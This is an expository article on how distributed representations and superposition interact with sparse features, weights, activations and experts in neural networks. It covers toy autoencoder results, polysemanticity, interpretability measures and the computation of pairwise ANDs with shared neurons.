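# How distributed representations interact with sparse weights and sparse activations in neural networks

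## Distributed representations and the different kinds of sparsity

In a distributed representation, several neurons together represent each feature of the input, and each neuron helps represent several features. A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as "this text is inside a quoted string". Most networks, including large language models, learn distributed representations during training, which makes them hard to interpret because a single neuron often has no single meaning. Sparsity means that most of the numbers in a set are zero. When features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, a network can represent many of them with the same neurons with little loss in performance. Researchers can also force many of a network's weights or activations to be zero, and some do so hoping to separate the features. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability,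 the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature may lie along one axis or along any direction that combines several axes.

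Most language models today are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers consist of heads that move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They map the stream onto a row of neurons, apply a nonlinear function and map the result back. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream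 as it has dimensions.

The coordinates of the residual stream, often called channels, are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the whole stream, and the weights that read from or write to it to match, would leave the outputs exactly the same. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of axes like these neurons a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to align with single neurons, though they often don't.

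### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definitions of local and distributed representations. A local representation uses one unit for each item. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each item, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. For example, three on/off units can represent three items locally, with one unit per item, or eight items with a distributed representation, because they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns.

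The joint code can name more items than the local code, but it cannot show two of them together, because each of its eight patterns already stands for a single item. The local code uses the same eight patterns to represent every combination of its three items, from none to all three. The joint code therefore suits cases where items appear one at a time.

Hinton and colleagues calculated how accurately n units can locate a point in a k-dimensional feature space, such as the position of a dot on a plane, when each unit responds to one zone of the space. If the zones are small and do not overlap, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. If the zones are large and overlap, accuracy grows as n × r^(k−1), where r is their radius, so doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space multiplies the accuracy by 32. Larger zones make each unit less precise, but the set of active units locates the point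 much more accurately. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding. It works only when the features are sparse, because if many features crowd together, every zone contains several of them and different combinations produce the same pattern. Rarely active units also carry less information. An on/off unit that is active half the time carries one bit, while one that is active 1% of the time carries about 0.08 bits.

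Overlapping patterns also affect what a network learns. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, learning that chimpanzees like onions automatically shifts what the network predicts about gorillas. This generalization is useful when the items are alike but harmful when they are unrelated. Hinton and colleagues called the harmful case interference.

### Composition and superposition

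"Distributed" has since come to mean two different things. Olah (2023) separates them in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note subtitled "Composition & Superposition", using an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. The example has sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. A second code uses eight neurons, four for colour and four for shape, and represents a red square by activating "red" and "square". A third uses only four neurons and gives each object its own pattern across them, which is possible because four on/off neurons have sixteen patterns.

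Olah argues that the eight-neuron code and the four-neuron code follow separate strategies, which he calls composition and superposition, rather than differing only in how distributed they are. In composition, independent features are represented separately and combine freely. A neuron in the next layer can respond to everything red with a single weight, but it cannot use a linear function to respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. Showing two objects at once also creates ambiguity, because a red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square. In the four-neuron code, the features share neurons, and a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

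The strategies trade off because they use the same limited set of activation patterns. A layer of m on/off neurons can represent about m features if the features can occur in any combination, or a number exponential in m if no two ever occur together. Real data fall between these extremes because most features are absent most of the time and many exclude one another. A large share of the possible combinations therefore never occurs, and a network can use the patterns this frees to represent more features.

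For superposition in real-valued layers there is now an exact definition. Let f_i be the value of feature i, zero when the feature is absent, and let the layer store it along a direction w_i. The layer's activation vector is then the sum

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call a set of features superposed if it meets two conditions. First, each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's in the set, meaning that their inner product is not zero. Second, a single decoder, a function from h back to the feature values, must be able to recover every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder reproduces. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopts the same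 definition.

Earlier work, including that of Elhage and colleagues, mostly defined superposition as having more features than dimensions. This is still the typical case, because a space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with at least one other. The overlaps can be slight, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Both definitions assume that a feature is a direction. This is true of many features but perhaps not all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) point to language models whose representations of the days of the week form a circle.

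When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others, which is the current sense of "interference". This is usually an error, but Prieto and colleagues found that it can help when features occur together. For example, a stored "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas".

Shi and colleagues give a case small enough to work out by hand. Two on/off features, each present independently with probability p, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2. The decoder outputs the first feature when h is positive and the second when h is negative. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is zero. This happens with probability p², so each feature has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. Giving the dimension to one feature and ignoring the other has an expected squared error of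 p. Sharing it has an expected squared error of 2p², which is fifty times smaller at p = 0.01. This accuracy requires a nonlinear decoder, since the best linear decoder has an R² of one half however rare the features are.

### Why polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Others are monosemantic and respond to only one. Interest in superposition grew out of attempts to explain this difference. A network in superposition will have polysemantic neurons because it represents more features than it has neurons, but a network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

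If two neurons each represent one feature, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating this code by 45 degrees changes the directions to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and a linear readout along each direction recovers each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to show why the definition has to concern feature directions and not neurons. Olah mentions rotated codes as a third, "trivial" sense of "distributed" and sets them aside, but they matter to anyone who interprets networks one neuron at a time.

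Besides rotation, Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as another explanation. Randomly switching off neurons, for example, can push a network to spread a feature redundantly over several of them. Their survey also describes 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons in models wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. *MonoQPM* (2026) starts from a classifier whose structure rules out superposition in its final features, but some of those features still look polysemantic.

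Some apparent cases of polysemanticity may not involve unrelated concepts. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), certain neurons in language models fire for a word in all its senses. Classifiers trained on these neurons identified the word 85% of the time and its sense only 42% of the time, which suggests that the neurons encode the word's form. How much each explanation contributes in any trained model is unknown, and Shi and colleagues found no measurement of it.

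### Four kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" is as overloaded a word as "distributed". Four meanings matter here.

| Kind | What is mostly zero or idle | Does the pattern change with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature sparsity | Feature values: each feature is present in few inputs | Yes; it is a property of the data |
| Activation sparsity | Activations: few neurons or channels are nonzero on any one input | Yes |
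| Weight sparsity | Entries of the weight matrices | No; the same weights are zero on every input |
| Expert sparsity | Whole parallel blocks of the network, called experts, of which only a few run on each token | Yes |

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector or matrix. A common way to enforce a given L0 is TopK, which keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, it turns (0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6).

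A small example shows that these properties come apart. Here are two weight matrices, each of which connects four input features to four neurons:

```
A =  1  0  0  0        B =  1  1  1  1
     0  1  0  0             1 -1  1 -1
     0  0  1  0             1  1 -1 -1
     0  0  0  1             1 -1 -1  1
```

Matrix A is weight-sparse, with an L0 of 4, while matrix B has the maximum L0 of 16. If all four features are present, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1). A maps it to (1, 1, 1, 1), with every neuron active, and B maps it to (4, 0, 0, 0), with only one active, so the sparse matrix produces the denser activations. If only the first feature is present, the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), and A activates one neuron while B activates all four. Data with sparse features can therefore produce dense activations, depending on the weights. B's code is as distributed as possible, since every neuron takes part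 in every feature, but it has no superposition because B's columns are perpendicular.

Expert sparsity differs from weight sparsity in the same way. Suppose a layer has two experts, each with its own copy of B, and a small router picks one of them for each token. Half of the layer's 32 weights are unused on any given token, yet none of the 32 is zero. Real mixture-of-experts models have far more experts and run only a few at a time, but their weight matrices are dense. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the same point to distinguish its models from mixture-of-experts models. In its sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Activation sparsity is set separately, with about one activation in four nonzero.

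### One kind of sparsity against the others

Feature sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. In the one-dimensional example above, the loss from sharing falls with the square of p, while the loss from leaving a feature out falls only in proportion to p, so the relative advantage of sharing grows as features become rarer. On this basis, Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one in which each feature has its own neuron.

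The other three kinds of sparsity are design choices, and many hope to use them to undo superposition. Gao and colleagues reason that if each neuron has only a few connections, training will discourage the model from spreading a concept over many channels. Limiting the number of active neurons likewise discourages spreading a feature over many of them. The argument for experts is about computation. A dense network computes every neuron on every input, even the many that are irrelevant to it, so it uses computation more efficiently when each neuron represents several features. If idle neurons required no computation, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without increasing the total. Mixture-of-experts models avoid computing some of the idle neurons, so Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in them.

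There is reason to doubt that this follows automatically, because zeros depend on the choice of coordinates and superposition does not. Rotating the two-neuron code by 45 degrees raised the L0 of its matrix from 2 to 4 but left every inner product unchanged. Forcing zeros back in can therefore align features with neurons, which would make the features much easier to interpret. But if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, some of them overlap wherever the zeros are, and the only ways to prevent this are to drop features or widen the layer. Sparsity helps with widening to the extent that it reduces the compute or memory a wider layer needs. Limiting the number of active neurons also doesn't ensure that each neuron represents only one feature. If cats and cars seldom appear together, one neuron that fires for both satisfies the limit just as well as two separate neurons would.

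### How researchers measure interpretability

Deciding whether sparsity has made a network easier to understand takes some measure of understanding, and the common ones measure different things.

Automated description scores are the easiest to obtain. A language model reads passages on which a neuron fires and writes a short description of what they share, and the score measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activity on other passages. A good score does not show that the network uses the feature, and it may not even show that training produced it. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders (wide networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units) score nearly as well on several evaluations when their directions barely move from random starting values. They also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the inputs that most activated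 a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activated a real neuron.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen feature from the network's activations. Probes can mislead by detecting a feature that the code arguably lacks or by missing one that it contains. In the local code for coloured shapes, a linear probe easily detects "red" by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although Olah notes that it seems wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature. Bereska and Gavves warn more generally that a powerful probe's accuracy may reflect its own ability to learn and reveal little about the network. In the code h = f_1 − f_2, a linear probe scores poorly on features that a nonlinear decoder recovers almost perfectly.

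Some studies probe one neuron at a time to see whether any neuron encodes a feature by itself. In the rotated code, if the features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear probe on one neuron predicts a feature with an R² of 0.5, while a probe on both neurons reaches 1. Single-neuron probes therefore test whether features align with individual neurons, not whether they are superposed.

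A circuit is a set of neurons or channels, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues use circuit size only as a proxy for interpretability, on the view that a behaviour should be easier to follow when fewer parts produce it. They measure size by counting edges, the nonzero weights between the circuit's parts. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has two edges. To compare models fairly, they search each one for the smallest circuit that reaches the same level of performance on a task. They also read some circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

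The search relies on ablation, which means setting a weight to zero, or a component's activation to zero or its average, and observing what changes. If a neuron's activation is usually close to 5, that value carries little information, but later layers may depend on it, so setting it to zero can do damage unrelated to the task. Gao and colleagues use the average over the training data. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Both tests help assess faithfulness, the degree to which an extracted circuit or description matches what the full model computes. Shi and colleagues rank such interventions above probes as evidence, and reserve the highest level for accounts that correctly predict the network's behaviour under changes they were not fitted to.

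## A small autoencoder that packs sparse features into few dimensions

Nobody knows beforehand what the features in a trained language model are, so every measure of interpretability involves some guesswork. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by making up the features. They generated vectors of random numbers, treated each number as the value of a feature, and trained a very small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, on these vectors. The autoencoder passes each vector through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then rebuilds it. Because the experimenters chose the features, they could read each feature's direction directly from the weights. Much of the theory of superposition, including several mathematical papers from 2026, concerns this model or close variants of it.

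### The model and its loss

The input f holds d feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. A matrix W with m rows and d columns, where m is smaller than d, turns f into the hidden vector h = Wf. Column i of W is the direction w_i of feature i. The decoder multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

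output = ReLU(W^T W f + b)

Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

|w_i|² f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i.

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the other features. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between output and input, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets.

Without the ReLU, training gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis (PCA, the standard linear method of compression) would. In this linear model, the harm from interference is always at least as large as the benefit of representing an extra feature. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative outputs for absent features into zeros, which are the correct values.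 A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, although it shrinks the outputs for features that are present. As features become rarer, a larger share of nonempty inputs contain just one feature, and the network gains more from overlaps that produce only these kinds of interference.

### Two codes worked out by hand

The one-dimensional code h = f_1 − f_2 from earlier is the smallest instance of the model, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. For on/off features at p = 0.05, the formulas of Shi and colleagues give an expected squared error of 2p² = 0.005 when the two features share the dimension and 0.05 when one is dropped. The ReLU decoder recovers each feature with an R² of about 0.95. A linear decoder reaches only 0.5 because the two features contribute equal variance to h, and rescaling h cannot separate them.

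The value of p below which sharing is better depends on the features' relative importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1, dropping the second gives a loss of I × p, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I) × p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I), which is one half for equally important features and about 0.09 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. As p falls below this threshold, the better of the two codes switches directly from W = (1, 0) to W = (1, −1).

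Elhage and colleagues found this jump both in closed-form losses and in training. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability p from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten models at each setting. They call the jump a phase change because the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath that adds another outcome for the version without a bias. When both features are common and important, they can point the same way, each with a weight near 0.71, so the layer stores roughly their sum.

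Shi and colleagues also work through the case of three features in a plane. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the output is exact for any t. If two features are active with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the output has the right features active but halves their values. If all three are active with equal values, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

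For on/off features at p = 0.05, the triangle's expected squared error is about 0.0039. The error is 0.005 if one feature gets its own dimension and the other two share the second. The triangle is therefore slightly better, and both arrangements are far better than dropping a feature.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the collisions with colours. The three directions stand for amounts of red, green and blue. Adding the same amount of all three leaves h unchanged, so a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three are present, every colour has its own point in the plane, and a suitable decoder could recover it exactly. The simple ReLU decoder therefore causes the halved values in the two-feature case, whereas the three-feature collision occurs because the code itself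 loses information.

### The shapes that training produced

Elhage and colleagues first trained models to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the two most important features had perpendicular directions and the other three were not represented. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, four features formed two antipodal pairs (pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions), and the fifth was still not represented. At 90%, the directions of all five formed a pentagon. Models with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, behaved similarly. As sparsity increased, the less important features began sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last.

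The changes are easier to see when all features are equally important and equally rare. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per represented feature did not fall smoothly as the features became rarer. It stayed at one half, the value for antipodal pairs, over a wide range. To look at features one by one, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature,

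D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. It equals 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others and falls as others overlap with it. In the triangle it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at a few such fractions, each of which belongs to a particular shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
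| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Larger arrangements break up into these pieces. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it, and the two groups do not interfere with each other. Making one feature rarer than the rest distorts a shape gradually until a different arrangement replaces it. In a pentagon of features that were each present 5% of the time, the others moved towards the feature that became rarer. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs that left it out. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be partly specific to the toy model.

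*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a more recent rerun, supports the general pattern. It reports that with as many dimensions as features, every feature got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features shared dimensions when each was absent from only 30% of inputs. With four or eight times as many, the change to sharing came when each was absent from nearer 60% of inputs. But with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent from 99% of inputs, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, so the study's cut-off of 0.1 would have classed all 160 as missing. Yet their directions were longer than those of features that had their own dimension, and the network rebuilt its inputs well. An even split of 20 dimensions among 160 features allows only 0.125 each, so a low dimensionality does not by itself mean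 that the network fails to represent a feature.

These experiments all used independent features, but features in real data are not independent. Elhage and colleagues also tried features that always appear together and features that never do. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions, where their interference is harmless. Features that always appeared together were perpendicular if there was room, lay side by side if there was less, and otherwise merged into one direction that represented their sum. In a ten-dimensional model with two groups of ten such features, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between groups.

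Prieto and colleagues found a similar dependence on width when they trained a ReLU autoencoder on correlated features. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay on a circle determined by the top principal components, and with six or more they formed antipodal pairs. How features share a layer therefore depends on their correlations as well as their rarity.

### How training divides the dimensions

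Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, offer an explanation of why some features get a whole dimension, some a fraction and some none. They define a feature's capacity by a formula equivalent to the dimensionality above, and prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most m. When this total is divided optimally, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if even the last bit of capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount, and none if even the first bit would reduce it by less.

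The shape of the returns decides whether any sharing occurs. If each extra bit of capacity is worth less than the one before, it can pay to spread capacity over many features. If each is worth more, the best allocation is all or nothing. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a related network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected loss is

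(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_(i≠j) (w_i · w_j)².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which is large when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first term is the error on the features themselves and the second is interference, so a higher kurtosis makes interference count for less relative to that error. Features can share dimensions only if κ exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve.

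A feature that equals +a or −a with total probability p, and is zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which puts the threshold at p = 1/3. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 20, and by the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature still gets a share of a dimension if it has at least about a tenth of the importance needed for a full one. These numbers apply to the quadratic network. The ReLU model shows the same three outcomes but has different thresholds. Features that share dimensions form one large block in the quadratic network and many small polygons in the ReLU model. This analysis does not include the additional resources needed to compute with stored features.

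### How much overlap is unavoidable

For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products of all ordered pairs add up to at least

d(d − m)/m.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof of the bound. The matrix W^T W contains all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when these m are equal, at m × (d/m)² = d²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d. The triangle meets the bound exactly, because its six ordered pairs contribute 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5, and the bound is 3 × (3 − 2)/2 = 1.5. The pentagon also meets it, at 7.5.

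Sets of directions that reach the minimum are called tight frames. They cover the space evenly, which makes W W^T a multiple of the identity matrix. Scherlis and colleagues showed that if a layer uses its whole capacity budget, its features split into mutually perpendicular blocks. Shi and colleagues describe these blocks as tight frames. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove the tight-frame result from the eigenvalues of W W^T and show that it applies to every shape in the table.

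They also tested the premise in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and up to 99% sparsity. The capacities added up to nearly m throughout, falling furthest short at high sparsity. The shortfall may be larger in extreme cases. In the rerun with 160 very rare features, the capacities add up to only about 13 of the 20 available. The theorem describes the geometry of a layer whose capacities add up to m, but does not prove that training always produces such a layer.

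Overlap between feature directions causes error only when a decoder reads the features back out. Suppose the d features stored in m dimensions are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Reading each feature along its own direction, with no ReLU, gives a total squared error of at least σ² d(d − m)/m. A linear decoder with freely chosen directions can do better, but Shi and colleagues show that its error is never below σ²(d − m). Storing m features perfectly and dropping the rest gives the same error, so under these conditions a linear decoder gains nothing from superposition.

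### Reading several features at once

That comparison uses the average error over all inputs. A stricter standard requires the decoder to recover the values to within a fixed tolerance on every input with at most k active features. A linear readout along direction w_i picks up interference from up to k active features, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with w_i. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, some pair of directions must overlap by about 1/√m, and in the worst case the interference terms all have the same sign. The error can then reach about k/√m, so m must grow like k² to keep it small.

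This argument leaves open whether better readout directions would allow a smaller width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg et al., 2026) proves that for any linear encoder and decoder, the width must grow at least as fast as k², up to logarithmic factors, provided the error tolerance is below one half and k is no larger than about log d. A width of order k² log d is enough. The total number of features can still be exponential in the width, as long as few are active together.

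Sparse optimization does much better than a linear readout. It searches for the sparsest set of feature values that would produce the observed h, usually by minimizing the sum of their absolute values. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, guarantee exact recovery at widths of about k log(d/k) for suitable matrices, including many random ones. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the required width, compared with roughly quadrupling it for a linear readout. But a single layer of a network does not perform this search in one step. Garg and colleagues found that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features that can be recovered under their worst-case standard.

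The last result is compatible with the toy examples, in which a ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.95, because the two consider different inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results for both kinds of input, using the toy model's own decoder, ReLU(W^T W f + b). They used on/off features and required only that the output be nonzero for exactly the active ones. If the decoder must succeed on every possible combination, it can handle about √m active features, in line with the k² rule. If the features occur at random and independently, it succeeds with high probability on up to about m/log d. This second limit is higher because random overlaps differ in sign and partly cancel, so k of them add up to something closer to √(k/m) than to k/√m.

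One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an inner product of 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair of directions. If at most three features are active, the reading for an absent feature is at most 3/7 and for a present one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four active, the reading for an absent feature can be as high as 4/7 and for a present one as low as 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. Ivanitskiy and colleagues still show an input with six active features that can be read correctly from this code.

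### Large versions of the toy model

The polygons appear when only a few features share a few dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained versions of the autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and the other with directions of nearly zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. Even then, the layer represented more features than it had dimensions. The share of features represented rose continuously with the layer's width until, at a critical width, every feature had a direction. The small models, in contrast, switched abruptly between shapes.

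The critical width grows like k log(d/k), where k is now the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, that is about 265, before a constant factor. The width for sparse optimization has the same expression, but here it marks the point at which representing every feature lowers the average error of a simple ReLU decoder. Guo and colleagues derived it from an approximation that treats interference as random noise and checked it against trained models, but did not prove it.

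In their account of the loss, most of the error well below the critical width comes from missing features, so it is proportional to k and extra width helps little. Well above the critical width, the error comes from interference, which grows roughly with k² and falls as 1/m. The two-feature example showed the same contrast, between p and p². When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones got directions first, the critical width was larger and the loss was lower.

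*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a full proof for an altered model, which has no bias, uses feature values symmetric around zero and replaces the ReLU with an odd power t^q, such as the cube. Without superposition, the encoder can lower the loss by at most order p × m, where p is the probability that a feature is active and m is the number of dimensions. With superposition, the best reduction is of order p × m^q if the features are very rare and there are more than m^q of them. For a cube and ten dimensions, these reductions are 10p and 1,000p, up to constants. The upper and lower bounds match when p is below about 1/m^q but leave a gap for denser features.

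### Sparse features in a dense layer

None of these codes needs a sparse hidden layer. The toy model applies no nonlinear function to h, so its feature directions can rotate together as freely as those in the residual stream, and nothing in the loss pushes a feature to align with a single neuron. Sparse features can therefore produce dense activations, as in the earlier example of matrix B. In the large models of Guo and colleagues, about 99.5% of the feature values are zero, but the hidden vector has essentially no zeros because it is a sum of some 50 directions that are not aligned with the axes. Seeing every neuron in a layer active on every input therefore tells us very little about how many features are present.

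An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute activations to the loss, can make the hidden layer sparse. The penalty removes the freedom to rotate the hidden layer, so features tend to line up with neurons, though not always one to a neuron. The polysemantic neurons mentioned earlier, in layers wide enough for every feature, arose under such a penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows that noise in the neurons can also cause it.

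The mechanism starts from the random initial weights, which connect each feature weakly to all m neurons. The reconstruction loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight. Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and one of them loses that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and both features keep the neuron, which represents one with positive values and the other with negative values.

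With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and each collides harmlessly with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about d²/(4m). For 256 features, that is about 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and still about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. These layers have no superposition under the older definition, although Prieto and colleagues' definition counts each such pair as superposed. Under either definition, the sharing is not caused by a lack of space, and widening the layer reduces the number of shared neurons only gradually.

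It is unclear how often this happens outside the toy setting. The training inputs in these experiments contained one feature at a time, so a shared neuron never caused an error. If the two features sometimes occurred together, they would cancel, and the loss would favor separating them. In the rerun of the original model, which drew its features independently, there was no sharing when there were as many dimensions as features.

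## Computing with shared neurons, and splitting them at a fixed number of weights

The toy autoencoder only has to reproduce its input. A layer in a working network must also compute new features from old ones, such as "French text inside quotation marks" from "French text" and "inside quotation marks". Computing each combination requires a nonlinear function, and a layer has only one per neuron. A layer computes in superposition if it computes more of these combinations than it has neurons.

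Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse features. Giving every feature its own neurons would take two ReLUs per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones, but the trained network shared neurons between features. According to Shi and colleagues, when a shared neuron wrongly raised the output for an unrelated feature, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero, the correct value.

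### Computing every pairwise AND

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far neurons can be shared in a simple task. The input has d on/off features, at most k of them active at once, and the layer must compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1) equals 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. Giving each pair its own neuron takes d(d − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

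Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each feature in the subset and 0 for the rest. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each possible connection exists with probability 0.05. Each feature then connects to about 500 neurons, and any two features share about 25. If only those two features are active, all 25 shared neurons output 1, so their average output is 1. If one of the two is active together with some third feature, the output is 1 only at the one or two shared neurons that also connect to the third feature, and the average is about 0.05. If neither is active but two other features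 are, the average is about 0.0025. Checking whether the average exceeds one half therefore usually shows correctly whether both features are active. Each neuron connects to about 50 features and helps compute about 1,225 ANDs.

These are typical values, and some pairs will have larger errors by chance. To keep the error below ε for every pair and every allowed input, Hänni and colleagues use a connection probability of log² d/√m, where m, the number of neurons, is of order log⁸ d/ε². The probability is then about ε/log² d, so the input weights are very sparse. For a million features and ε = 0.1, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, about one weight in 4,000 is nonzero. The code is still highly distributed, since each neuron reads about 250 features and the readout for one pair averages over about log⁴ d neurons, or roughly 158,000.

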